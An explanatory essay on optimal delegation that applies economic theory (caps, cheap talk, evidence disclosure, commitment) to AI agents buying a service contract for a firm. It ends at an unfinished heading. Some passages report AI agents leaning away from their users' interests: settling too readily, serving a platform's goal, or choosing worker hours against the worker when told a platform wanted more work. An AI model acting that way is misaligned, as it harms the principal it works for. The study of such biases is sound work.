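# Optimal delegation and how much discretion to give AI negotiators

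## What does it mean to give an AI negotiator discretion?

Delegation means handing a decision to someone else. In economics, the principal is the person or organisation whose interests the decision should serve, and the agent is whoever decides or negotiates on the principal's behalf. An agent has discretion when it may choose among several decisions without asking first. Managers act as agents for shareholders, and estate agents act for people selling a house. AI systems have recently begun to act as agents too. OpenAI released its first AI agent, a program that uses a web browser by typing and clicking, in January 2025 (Hadfield and Koh, *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). Su's *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026) describes personal agents that keep an account, a mailbox and a long-term memory, and that work through an open-ended stream of tasks.

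Buying and bargaining are obvious jobs for such a system, but the principal then faces the old problem of how much freedom to give an agent. The agent usually knows more about the deal at hand than the principal does, which is much of the reason for having an agent. It may also lean towards a somewhat different deal from the one the principal would choose. More freedom lets the agent use what it knows, but also lets it steer towards that different deal.

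### A firm, an agent and a service contract

Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent buy a yearly service contract for its computers. The right amount to spend depends on things the firm has no time to study, such as how often its machines fail and what each supplier's package includes. The firm knows only that the right amount is between $10,000 and $20,000, with every amount in that range equally likely. The agent learns the exact amount from the repair logs and the quotes, but if nobody stops it, it spends $1,000 more than that.

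The facts that determine the right figure are called the state. The agent has these facts and the firm does not. The agent's bias is the gap between the decision it would choose and the one the firm would choose with the same facts, which here is $1,000. The term does not imply prejudice or an inner life. Saying that an AI agent "prefers" $14,000 when $13,000 is right means only that it would pick $14,000.

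Spending too little hurts the firm as well as spending too much, because a contract that is too small leaves machines without cover. Economists usually measure the harm as the square of the error, so that large errors weigh more than small ones. An error of $1,000 then counts as 1 point of harm, an error of $2,000 as 4 and an error of $5,000 as 25. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the canonical set-up: one number to choose, one hidden state, a constant upward bias, squared losses and no payments between the two sides.

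Commitment is the principal's ability to fix rules in advance and keep to them afterwards. It matters because the agent's choice reveals what the agent knows. Once the agent has settled on a $14,000 contract, a firm that knows the agent leans $1,000 high can work out that $13,000 was right, and it will want to cancel and buy the cheaper package. An agent that foresees this correction can pick $15,000 to begin with. The firm then has to guess how much the agent has padded its choice, which makes the choice a less reliable guide to the facts. A firm that has bound itself not to interfere doesn't have to guess, but it has to accept the $14,000 contract.

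### From a fixed instruction to full freedom

The firm can choose among five broad arrangements. The table shows the result of each when the right spend is $13,000 and when it is $19,500, assuming the agent openly recommends or proposes the figure it prefers.

| Arrangement | What the agent may do | Right spend $13,000 | Right spend $19,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | Place an order for $15,000 | Buys at $15,000 | Buys at $15,000 |
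| Advice only | Recommend a figure; the firm chooses and buys | Recommends $14,000 | Recommends $20,500 |
| Approval of each deal | Negotiate a deal; the firm signs or refuses | Proposes $14,000 | Proposes $20,500 |
| Freedom within limits | Buy at any price up to $19,000 | Buys at $14,000 | Buys at $19,000 |
| Full freedom | Buy at any price | Buys at $14,000 | Buys at $20,500 |

At one end of the range, the firm gives a fixed instruction, and its best choice is the middle figure, $15,000. This misses by up to $5,000 in either direction, and the average harm is 8.33 points. At the other end, the agent has full freedom and always misses by exactly $1,000, so the average harm is 1 point. The firm gains far more from the agent's knowledge than it loses from the agent's lean, and full freedom remains better until the lean reaches about $2,900. This ranking depends less on the odds than one might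 expect. He and colleagues study a principal who has no idea how likely each state is and therefore judges every rule by its worst case. Applied to this example, their result implies that full freedom is at least as good as a fixed order for any lean up to $5,000.

Limits on discretion can produce better results than full freedom. A cap of $19,000 changes nothing when the right spend is $13,000, but when the right spend is $19,500, it replaces a $1,000 overspend with a $500 shortfall. The best cap can be calculated exactly and depends on how far the negotiator leans toward overspending.

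Advice and approval look safer because the firm makes the final decision, but advice depends on the agent's candour, and approval depends on whether the firm knows enough to tell a good deal from a poor one. If the agent candidly reports the figure it prefers and the firm knows the agent's lean, the firm can subtract $1,000 and get the right spend every time, which is better than any cap. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe superiors who "rubber-stamp" proposals they don't know enough to judge, because choosing blindly for themselves would probably turn out worse. A firm in that position formally approves each deal, but its agent has close to full freedom.

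Even the strictest of these arrangements leaves the agent some choice. An order to spend $15,000 does not settle the supplier, the notice period or the response time. *Governing AI Agents (2025)*, a legal study, gives the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not specify which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market to them. American agency law has long recognized that instructions are incomplete, and it requires a human agent to interpret them reasonably and sometimes to ask the principal for clarification. The example with a single price is therefore a simplification, because a real principal grants some discretion deliberately and some by leaving details unspecified.

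### Limits in place of pay

A firm with a human buyer has another tool. It can tie her pay to the result, and in the example a simple version of this removes the lean altogether. Suppose the buyer's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the purchase and her own favourite figure, in the same points as before. The firm docks her pay by an amount that is worth *t* points to her for every $1,000 she spends. If the right spend is *s* and she buys at *a*, both in thousands of dollars, she will make

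(*a* − *s* − 1)² + *ta*

as small as possible, and she does so by choosing *a* = *s* + 1 − *t*/2. With *t* = 2 she buys exactly what the firm would have bought. The firm can leave her entirely free, and a cap would only get in the way.

Without such payments, the firm can still decide which choices are open to the agent. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that when a principal cannot promise payments that depend on what happens, designing a contract reduces to committing to a set of decisions and letting the agent choose its favourite. Economists call this set the delegation set. When the set is one unbroken range, such as any spend up to $19,000, they call the arrangement interval delegation.

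Models of human agents often leave out pay for simplicity. Aghion and Tirole, for instance, assume that the subordinate is infinitely averse to income risk, so that money cannot motivate him, and they say they do this to simplify the exposition. For AI agents, the assumption that money cannot motivate the agent is much closer to the truth. Bonuses work through self-interest, and according to *Governing AI Agents*, AI agents arguably have none. It quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer might one day build self-interest into an agent, but that would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to fix. A bonus also wouldn't help an agent that chooses badly because it lacks skill.

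Two sets of experiments tested the effect of incentives written into prompts. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked five AI models difficult science and engineering questions, adding threats or promises of tips of up to a trillion dollars. They repeated each question 25 times under each wording and found no meaningful overall effect, although a story about a mother with cancer raised one model's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 percentage points. Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks and detected no effect from incentive wording (p = 0.62). Neither set of experiments involved bargaining, and the first used models from 2024 and early 2025. A promise in a prompt is also a weak test of incentives because nobody pays the promised money.

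Su makes this last objection too. On Su's definition, an incentive must be something the principal can set, depend on verified results, and change what the agent can do or gain. Computing time, memory and permission to use tools could all qualify for an agent that persists from one task to the next. When Su's system gave the models more resources for the hardest group of tasks, success rose from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This is good evidence that resources help, but not that the prospect of earning them would change how an agent spends a client's money, because more computing improves the work whether or not the agent has anything to gain. Su's evidence on earned rewards comes from a simulation in which the agents are built to respond to incentives.

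Money can, however, influence the company behind the agent, though current pricing does this badly. *Teaming Up with AI (2026)* points out that charging by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use, can reward wordiness, while a flat subscription can reward cheaper and worse service. *Contracting for LLM Delegation (2026)* finds a similar conflict in billing by computation and derives a contract that pays by result instead. Such contracts are still proposals, but if they spread, a large customer might use them to get a better model assigned to its purchases. A small firm that buys one contract a year on standard terms is unlikely to manage this, so it would still rely mainly on limits to the agent's discretion.

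A more basic objection is that the firm could simply tell the agent to aim $1,000 lower. If the firm knew the exact size of the bias and the agent obeyed, the bias would disappear, and so would the need for limits. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal can, in principle, choose the preferences of an AI bargainer much more flexibly than those of a human one, but they are less hopeful about doing so in practice. They liken the rewards that developers use in training to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every case, and conclude of AI agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The right limits therefore depend on the bias that remains after the firm has given the best instructions it can, and a real firm will seldom know the size of that bias as exactly as the firm in the example does.

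### Where an AI agent's lean comes from

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Their choices can still differ from what a user wants in several ways.

An agent may misread its instructions, or fill a gap in them with a guess the user would not have made. It may carry over habits from training. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 simulated price negotiations each and found that every model kept its own bargaining style, whatever kind of opponent it faced. An agent may also agree to deals too readily. In the same test, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement in 99.9% of the cases where a deal was possible but captured only 52% of the value at stake, against 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the models almost never agreed when no price could suit both sides. Finally, an agent may serve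 somebody else's goal, such as a platform's interest in more transactions.

The limit itself can add to the agent's bias. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game (2025)*, buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. An AI buyer that knows its cap is $19,000 may treat $18,900 as a success when it should have spent $13,000. The standard theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a cap removes options without changing the agent's preferences.

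The lean may also vary, or be downward. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, asked five models to choose a worker's weekly hours from a list that showed how well each option served the worker. The models picked the best option every time when told to act as a faithful assistant. When the prompt added that a platform wanted more completed work, Claude mostly stayed with the worker's best option, GLM mostly chose fewer hours, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen sometimes chose fewer and sometimes more. A constant lean of $1,000 is convenient for learning the theory, but a firm would have to measure its own agent's lean before relying on such a figure.

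### Where the theory came from

The economics of delegation grew out of a question about employers' authority. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared a sales contract, which settles in advance what one side will deliver, with an employment contract, which lets the employer choose the worker's task later from the range the worker will accept. Simon called this range the "area of acceptance". He asked when both sides would prefer an employment contract to a sales contract, and what limits they would rationally place on the employer's authority.

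Bengt Holmström reversed the problem in work that began in 1977 and led to the 1984 paper *On The Theory of Delegation*. In his version, the limits fall on the subordinate, who knows more than the boss but has slightly different preferences, and the question is which decisions the boss should leave open. The service contract is a problem of this type.

Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. They traced the gap between the two to who holds the information, so an overloaded superior can keep every right to decide and still lose control. In their model, delegation also does more than save the superior's time. It motivates the subordinate, who puts less effort into finding good projects if he expects to be overruled.

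## What range of decisions should an agent be free to choose from?

Holmström's problem is to find the delegation set that gives the principal the best average result when pay cannot depend on results and the agent picks its own favourite from whatever the set contains. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, states the problem in a single formula. With *P* for the principal's payoff and *A* for the agent's, it amounts to this:

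choose the set *D* that maximises the average of *P*(*a*(*s*), *s*), where *a*(*s*) is the decision in *D* that maximises *A*(*a*, *s*).

The principal chooses *D* before anyone knows the state *s*. The agent then learns *s* and takes the decision it likes best.

### Why a list of permitted decisions is enough

A firm can do no better by committing to a formula that turns the agent's reports into purchases than by letting the agent choose from a list. Under any formula, the agent can work out which purchase follows from each report and send the report that leads to the purchase it likes best. For example, if the formula is "buy for $1,000 less than the agent reports", an agent that wants to spend $14,000 will report $15,000. The firm would get the same results by listing every purchase that some report can produce and letting the agent choose.

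The equivalence also holds in reverse, because a firm can turn any list into a formula by promising to buy whichever item the agent names. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) quotes Holmström making the same point, that a principal who delegates is in effect requesting a report and "promising to act on the information in a particular way".

The argument assumes that the agent distorts its reports whenever that benefits it. If the agent were candid, the firm could subtract its bias. The argument also excludes formulas that involve chance, such as drawing lots between two purchases, but in the standard case below, lotteries do not help a principal who knows the probability of each state.

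### Finding the best cap

The algebra is simpler on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for $10,000 and 1 for $20,000. Every state *s* on this scale is equally likely. If the agent buys at *a*, the firm loses (*a* − *s*)² and the agent loses (*a* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is the agent's upward bias. A bias of $1,000 means *b* = 0.1.

An agent that leans high needs no lower limit, so suppose the firm sets only a cap, *c*. The agent buys at its favourite figure, *s* + *b*, as long as this is below the cap. Once *s* rises above *c* − *b*, the agent's favourite figure is above the cap, so the cap binds and the agent buys at *c*.

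In all the cases where the cap binds, the firm ends up with the same purchase. Under squared losses, the best single figure for a group of cases is their average. The cap binds for states from *c* − *b* up to 1, and their average is (1 + *c* − *b*)/2. The best cap must equal this average:

*c* = (1 + *c* − *b*)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

This cap binds whenever *s* is above 1 − 2*b*. As the bias grows, the cap falls and binds more often. At *b* = 1/2, the cap is at the middle of the scale and binds in every state, so the agent has no discretion. For any larger bias, a fixed order at 1/2 remains best.

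Amador and Bagwell (2013) show in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* that the principle behind this calculation holds for a much wider class of preferences than the standard case. A cap can be the best one only if the errors it causes balance out across the cases where it binds.

The firm's average loss has two parts. In a share 1 − 2*b* of cases, the agent is free and overspends by exactly *b*, which costs *b*² each time. In the remaining share, 2*b*, the error runs evenly from *b* too much to *b* too little, and the average square of such an error is *b*²/3. The total is

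*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

The average loss is *b*² under full freedom and 1/12 under a fixed order. In the cases where the cap binds, it cuts the average loss from full freedom by two thirds. It has no effect in the other cases.

### What the cap is worth

The next table converts these results back into dollars for the service contract. "Typical error" means the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.

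| Agent's lean | Best cap | Cases where the cap binds | Typical error with the cap | Typical error with full freedom | Typical error with a fixed $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $19,500 | 10% | $483 | $500 | $2,887 |
| $1,000 | $19,000 | 20% | $931 | $1,000 | $2,887 |
| $2,500 | $17,500 | 50% | $2,041 | $2,500 | $2,887 |
| $4,000 | $16,000 | 80% | $2,733 | $4,000 | $2,887 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | 100% | $2,887 | $5,000 | $2,887 |

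With a lean of $1,000, the cap lowers the typical error by only $69 compared with full freedom. With a lean of $2,500, full freedom is not much better than a fixed order, and the cap helps more. At $4,000, full freedom would be much worse than a fixed order, but a $16,000 cap still lets the firm get a little value from what the agent knows.

In this model, some cap is always better than full freedom. Without one, an agent with a $1,000 lean will sometimes spend more than $20,000, which is never the right amount, so the firm can rule out those purchases without losing anything useful. The exact figure matters less, since for this agent any cap between $18,000 and $21,000 gives a better average result than no cap. A cap above $21,000 never restricts the agent, and one below $18,000 is worse than no cap.

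### When the agent should have more room

Discretion should grow as the agent's preferences move closer to the principal's. Holmström established this result, according to the annotated reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025). In the standard case, it follows from the formula *c* = 1 − *b*, where *c* is the best cap and *b* is the agent's lean. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, extend the result to leans that vary by state, where the best cap falls if the lean rises in every state.

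Discretion should also grow with the principal's uncertainty. Suppose the firm knows only that the right amount lies in a band of width *W*, with every amount equally likely. The best cap is then one lean below the top of the band, and the agent gets its favourite figure in a share 1 − 2*b*/*W* of cases, where *b* is the lean, now in dollars. For a band from $10,000 to $20,000 and a $1,000 lean, that share is 80%. If someone at the firm reads the repair logs and narrows the band to between $13,000 and $17,000, the best cap drops to $16,000 and the share to 50%. If the band shrinks to between $14,000 and $16,000, the firm should fix the amount at $15,000. Its typical error will then be $577, compared with $1,000 if it leaves the agent free.

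The agent and its bias are the same in all three cases, so a sensible limit depends on the decision as well as on the agent. A firm that takes the cap from a purchase it barely understands and applies it to one it understands well will give the agent too much discretion.

### When one unbroken range is best

The derivation assumed that the permitted decisions form a single range with no gaps. To see why this is right in the standard case, suppose the agent leans $1,000 high and the firm forbids any purchase between $14,000 and $16,000. When the right amount is between $13,000 and $14,000, the agent now spends $14,000, which brings the purchase closer to the right amount. When the right amount is between $14,000 and $15,000, the agent spends $16,000, which takes it further away. The average overspend in these cases stays at $1,000, but the errors vary more. Because losses are squared, the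 average harm rises from 1 point to 1.33.

The two effects balance only because every amount is equally likely. If lower amounts were much more common, the hole would lower the agent's choice more often than it raised it, and the principal could be better off with the hole. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek give a test for when the agent's upward lean, *b*, is constant. Let *f*(*s*) be the density of the state, which measures how likely values near *s* are, and let *F*(*s*) be the chance that the state is *s* or lower. If *F*(*s*) + *b* *f*(*s*) rises throughout the range, a cap is best. If it falls throughout, the principal should fix the decision herself.

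Equal odds always pass this test, but other odds may not. Suppose small contracts are the most common and the likelihood of an amount falls by 63% with every extra $2,000. A cap is then best for leans of up to $2,000. For larger leans, the firm should ignore the agent and order the average amount, which is about $11,900. Alonso and Matouschek also show that for any smooth distribution, a cap is best if the lean is small enough, though how small it must be depends on the distribution.

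These conditions came out of several decades of work. Holmström proved in 1977 that a best delegation set exists, but apart from one example with squared losses, he looked for the best set only among single ranges. Later economists relaxed the assumptions of the standard case one at a time:

| Work | What it allows to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Shibano, 1991 | A bias that changes with the state along a straight line | A single range is best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state; otherwise two separate decisions are best |
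| Martimort and Semenov, 2006 | The odds of each state, with a constant bias | A condition on the odds that guarantees a single range is best |
| Alonso and Matouschek, 2008 | Both the odds and the bias, with squared losses | An exact condition, which holds whenever preferences are close enough |
| Amador and Bagwell, 2013 | Losses that need not be squared | Conditions that guarantee a single range is best, and that are also necessary for a family of preferences that includes squared losses |

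Amador and Bagwell also offer a simpler test for an agent whose upward bias does not depend directly on what it privately knows. A cap is best if higher states are at least as likely as lower ones and the agent's payoff is never more than twice as sharply curved as the principal's. The second condition means roughly that the agent does not care far more about small misses than the principal does. When no single range is best, the best set may consist of two ranges, and *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives sufficient conditions for this.

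Amador and Bagwell also consider letting the agent exceed its limit, but only if it goes through a wasteful procedure that burdens both sides equally. With squared losses like those in the service contract, this adds nothing to a well-chosen cap, so the firm would gain nothing from letting its agent go above $19,000 after completing a tedious form. A form could help if it provided facts that the firm could check, because the firm would then know more. Tedium would also be a weak deterrent for an AI agent, which can fill in forms with very little effort.

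### An agent that responds too little

Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, identified an exception to the single range when the agent's favourite decision shifts much less than it should as the facts change.

Suppose the buying agent favours the middle of the price range. It wants to spend $14,000 when the right amount is $10,000 and $16,000 when the right amount is $20,000, and its preferred amount rises in a straight line in between. If it is free to spend any amount, its typical error is $2,309. If the firm instead allows only a basic contract at $12,500 or a large one at $17,500, the agent picks whichever is closer to its preferred amount. It therefore picks the basic contract when the right amount is below $15,000 and the large one when it is above, and its typical error falls to $1,443.

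The two-point set works because this agent knows which direction to move in but won't move far enough. Removing the options in between forces it to act on what it knows. He and colleagues similarly describe a gap as drawing more extreme choices from an agent whose preferred decision responds too weakly to the state. When every state is equally likely and the bias changes linearly, gaps start to help the principal once the agent's preferred decision moves less than half as far as the principal's as the state changes.

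A firm could easily miss this kind of bias if it measured only the agent's average bias. The agent in the example overspends on small contracts and underspends on large ones, and these errors average out to zero, so the firm would conclude that the agent was faithful and give it full freedom. To choose the right limit, the firm also needs to know how strongly the agent's spending responds when the facts change.

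### Limits on trade negotiators

Governments have long used delegation sets for human negotiators. Under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, the US Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts of up to 50% with other countries. Congress lowered the general limit to 15% in 1955, set it at 20% in 1958 and returned it to 50% in 1962. Bagwell and Amador (2019), in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, treat Congress as the principal and the executive as an agent biased towards lower tariffs. During the talks, the executive also learns things Congress does not know, such as whether the other country is likely to weaken its concessions through quotas or delays. Under fairly general conditions, and most clearly when the bias is small, Congress does best to set a floor below which the negotiators may not cut a tariff.

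Limits agreed between countries have the same form. Members of the World Trade Organization promise to keep tariffs at or below agreed maximums, and many charge less. Amador and Bagwell point out that their model predicts this, since a good cap binds only in some cases. Both examples support this form of limit, but they are weaker evidence for its level, because negotiators could have worked under a 50% limit even if 50% was the wrong figure.

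The trade talks also illustrate a drawback of limits that the basic model omits. In some years Congress asked a commission to work out how far each tariff could fall without serious harm to American producers. The president could go further, but had to explain the decision publicly. During the talks of 1961 and 1962, the American side could not match a European offer of 20% cuts for fear of breaching these limits. Bagwell and Amador deliberately leave out the possibility that a limit changes the other side's behaviour. A supplier that knows the firm's agent can spend $19,000 may well ask for $19,000, and the derivation of the cap does not allow for this.

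### If the firm misjudges the lean

The best cap depends on the agent's lean, which a firm may estimate wrongly. Suppose the firm believes the lean is $1,000 and sets a $19,000 cap, but the true lean is $2,500. The typical error is $2,149, not far above the $2,041 under the best cap and well below the $2,500 under full freedom. Overestimating the lean can make a cap worse than none. If the firm sets a $17,500 cap for an agent that leans only $1,000, the typical error is $1,097, compared with $1,000 under full freedom.

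If the firm is wrong about which way the agent leans, the cap is useless. An agent that leans $1,000 low will never reach $19,000, and the firm would need a minimum of $11,000 instead. A principal who is truly uncertain about the agent's preferences faces a different problem from one who has made a small measurement error. Tanner (2018) studies the first case in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*.

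### If the firm does not know the odds

The cap's advantage over full freedom also depends on knowing how likely each state is. For a principal who judges every rule by its worst case, He and colleagues prove that no fixed delegation set of any shape can beat the better of full freedom and a fixed order. In the service contract, an agent under a $19,000 cap still overspends by the full $1,000 whenever the right amount is below $18,000, so the worst case is as bad as under full freedom. The cap helps on average, but the firm cannot compute that average without knowing the odds.

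Such a principal can do better by choosing the limits at random. Suppose the agent leans $5,000 high. The firm could set the purchase at $12,500 with probability one third and otherwise let the agent choose anything from $15,000 to $20,000. This lowers the worst-case expected harm from 25 points to 18.75. The best random rule always allows one default purchase, never allows purchases just above it, and sometimes allows a range of higher purchases. This rule is still best in the worst case if the firm knows only an upper limit on the agent's lean.

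The gain shrinks quickly as the lean gets smaller. According to the formula in He and colleagues' main theorem, the best random rule lowers the worst-case typical error from $5,000 to about $4,080 for a $5,000 lean, and from $2,500 to $2,438 for a $2,500 lean. For a $1,000 lean, the improvement is 6 cents. A firm that knows nothing about the odds but is confident that its agent leans only slightly can therefore let it choose freely within the plausible range and lose almost nothing by this standard.

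### If the firm cannot keep its word

A firm that delegates within a cap must accept purchases that it knows are slightly too large. Alonso and Matouschek study how much commitment this takes. The firm has only limited reason to overrule the agent, because the agent never exceeds the firm's preferred figure by more than the lean. When the agent buys at the cap, the firm has no reason to overrule it, since $19,000 is what the firm would choose if it knew only that the right amount was above $18,000.

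In Alonso and Matouschek's model, a principal deals with a series of agents, and the facts of each case become public afterwards. If she overrules one agent, later agents stop trusting her and she has to rely on less informative advice. For the service contract with a $1,000 lean, their condition implies that the firm will keep its word if it values each year's result at least about a third as much as the previous year's. If the principal's power to commit is smaller than the lean, she does best to offer a menu of separate options instead of a continuous range. For example, a dean might let a department hire either two junior professors or one senior one, but not three juniors, even when the junior search goes well.

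A firm may find it easier to commit to an AI buyer's decisions if the agent's orders are legally binding. The firm then cannot go back on them, which largely removes the commitment problem unless a supplier offers free cancellation. But commitment may also be harder with an AI buyer, because the threat of lost trust works only if the agent knows how the firm treated earlier agents. A new copy of a model with no record of past deals would not know, so it could not hold the firm to its promise.

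### If the agent is not fully informed

The standard case also assumes that the agent knows the state exactly. *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013) instead gives the agent a signal that is correct with probability *p* and pure noise otherwise. The agent does not know which it has received, so a sensible agent moves its estimate towards the middle. With *p* = 0.8, a signal of $20,000 justifies an estimate of $19,000, and a signal of $10,000 an estimate of $11,000.

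A less reliable signal narrows the range of sensible estimates, so there is less to gain from discretion. For a $1,000 lean, the best cap falls from $19,000 with a perfect signal to $18,000 when *p* = 0.8. When *p* = 0.2, sensible estimates run only from $14,000 to $16,000, and the firm should make a fixed order at $15,000. So an agent can lose its discretion because its signal is less reliable, even if its lean stays the same.

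These figures assume that the agent allows for its own errors. An overconfident agent would treat every signal as exact, so its spending would vary too much with the signals it received. The firm would have to measure this fault separately from a constant bias.

If the agent knows how reliable its information is and the firm does not, the firm can sometimes find out by offering the agent a choice of limits. Kováč and Krähmer show that a better-informed agent may accept a set that contains only high and low decisions, because it expects to learn which of them is right. A poorly informed agent prefers a moderate range. Offering both is worthwhile only when the difference in ability is large compared with the lean. Otherwise, a single range for everyone is best. The model treats the quality of the information as given; if the agent must spend effort or money to learn the facts, the best set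 may be different.

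## When is it better to take an agent's advice than to let it decide?

A firm that doesn't want to let an agent decide what to buy can ask it for a recommendation and make the decision itself. This works perfectly if the agent is candid and the firm knows the agent's bias, but economists who study advice start by assuming that the agent will say whatever leads to the purchase it prefers.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

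An agent that expects the firm to subtract $1,000 from its recommendation will add $1,000 to it. A firm that expects this will subtract $2,000, and the agent then does best to add $2,000. The agent can offset any correction it expects, so the firm cannot rely on any exact figure.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that some information can still get through. In their model, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the state lies in. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them does not reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check them. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired errors in the original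 proof, but the theorem was correct.

In the service contract, an agent that wants to spend $1,000 more than the right amount can say only "low", meaning below $13,000, or "high". The firm then spends the middle of the range, which is $11,500 or $16,500. The agent no longer gains by exaggerating, because that would raise spending too far. When $12,000 is right, for example, the agent prefers $13,000. It says "low" because the firm then spends $1,500 less than the agent wants, whereas "high" would lead it to spend $3,500 more.

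The dividing line must fall where the agent is indifferent between the two messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a course at MIT, derives the general condition. For the service contract, let *x* be the dividing line and *b* the lean, both in thousands of dollars. The firm spends (10 + *x*)/2 after "low" and (*x* + 20)/2 after "high", and the point halfway between these purchases is 7.5 + *x*/2. At the dividing line, the agent's favourite figure, *x* + *b*, must equal that halfway point:

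*x* + *b* = 7.5 + *x*/2, which gives *x* = 15 − 2*b*.

A lean of $1,000 puts the line between "low" and "high" at $13,000, and a lean of $2,500 puts it at $10,000, the bottom of the scale, so no amount would count as "low." The agent would then always say "high," and the firm would learn nothing and order $15,000.

Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the lean, so a smaller lean leaves room for more ranges. With a $1,000 lean, three ranges would take up more than $12,000, but the scale is only $10,000 long. With a $500 lean, three ranges fit, divided at about $11,333 and $14,667.

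| Agent's lean | Ranges the agent can credibly distinguish | Typical error with advice | Typical error with full freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7 | $575 | $100 |
| $500 | 3 | $1,262 | $500 |
| $1,000 | 2 | $1,756 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | 2 | $2,466 | $2,000 |
| $2,500 | 1 (no information) | $2,887 | $2,500 |
| $4,000 | 1 (no information) | $2,887 | $4,000 |

These are the best results strategic advice can give. There is always another equilibrium in which the agent's messages carry no information and the firm ignores them. With squared losses, both sides prefer the equilibrium that conveys the most information, so the agent also loses because it cannot credibly report an exact figure.

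### Loss of control against loss of information

Dessein compared advice with delegation in 2002. *Information Acquisition in Repeated Relationships* (Gautier and Paolini, 2005) explains the tradeoff he described. A principal who delegates loses some control because the agent follows its own preferences, while one who keeps the decision loses information because the agent's advice is vague. Dessein concluded that delegation is better when the agent's bias is small relative to the principal's uncertainty.

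A small bias favors letting the agent decide over taking its advice, because even a slight bias means the person it advises can't believe its exact figures. Cutting the bias from $1,000 to $100 reduces the typical error to a tenth of what it was if the agent has full freedom to decide, but only to about a third if it gives advice.

The formula for the average loss shows how far the result extends in the standard case. On the scale from 0 to 1, advice that distinguishes *N* ranges costs the firm

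1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

When *N* is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least *b*², which is the entire loss from giving the agent full freedom. So whenever the agent can credibly communicate any information, the firm does better to let it decide.

The firm should keep the decision when the lean is above about $2,900, because a fixed order then beats full freedom, but the agent's advice has no value at that point. The threshold rises with the firm's uncertainty, since full freedom is better as long as the band of plausible amounts is at least about 3.5 times as wide as the lean. Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, tested a game beyond this kind of threshold, where delegating was worse than deciding without any information from the agent. Their principals almost always kept the decision, and their agents told the truth.

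Delegation within limits does better still. Wolitzky points out that a principal who delegates can achieve more outcomes than one who listens to cheap talk, because she can commit to purchases she would not choose after hearing the message. She can also replicate anything that advice achieves. If the firm permits only two purchases, at $11,500 and $16,500, the agent will pick between them just as it would have chosen between the messages "low" and "high". The best delegation set therefore cannot do worse than strategic advice, and for a $1,000 lean, the best cap reduces the typical error to $931.

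In the same example, advice and delegation lead to the same result if suppliers offer only those two contracts, because the firm will follow the agent's recommendation each time.

### When the agent's knowledge is not fixed

Dessein assumes that the agent already has the facts. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, an expert chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision, he finds out which action is best for himself. But if he will only advise, he knows that the principal will discount advice based on that kind of research. In some problems this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and advice then beats delegation. A firm would get this benefit from an AI buyer only if the AI adjusted its research to its role, rather than reading the same logs and quotes in either case.

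Taking advice can also be better than delegating when the principal cannot delegate to whoever has the facts. Liang studies a minister who depends on a senior official, who depends on a junior one. Only the junior official knows the facts, and the minister can neither talk to him nor give him the decision. Delegating to the senior official gives control to someone who must rely on the junior official's account. A buying agent that gets its facts from a seller's chatbot is in much the same position as the senior official.

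Repeated decisions can favour delegation, because the principal can learn from the agent's choices. In Gautier and Paolini's two-period example, the agent makes the first choice and the principal makes the second. If the agent always picked its favourite project, the principal would learn nothing and might then make a second choice that hurts the agent. An agent whose bias is not too large therefore does better to let its first choice reflect the facts. The principal learns more from that choice than from asking the agent, so delegation can be worthwhile even when it would not be for a single decision. The argument requires an agent that considers next year's contract when it negotiates this year's.

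### If the firm can check the facts

Advice is much more useful when the agent must support it with evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the agent must attach the repair logs and quotes to its recommendation. If anything is missing, the firm assumes the evidence supports only the smallest contract and spends $10,000. An agent whose evidence supports $13,000 would rather show it and get a $13,000 contract than hide it and get a $10,000 one. The same holds for every amount above the minimum, so the agent always discloses its evidence. The firm therefore always spends the right amount, which no cap can achieve.

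The firm must know which documents should exist and be able to read them. If the agent writes a summary of the logs, that summary is cheap talk again.

### If the agent reports honestly anyway

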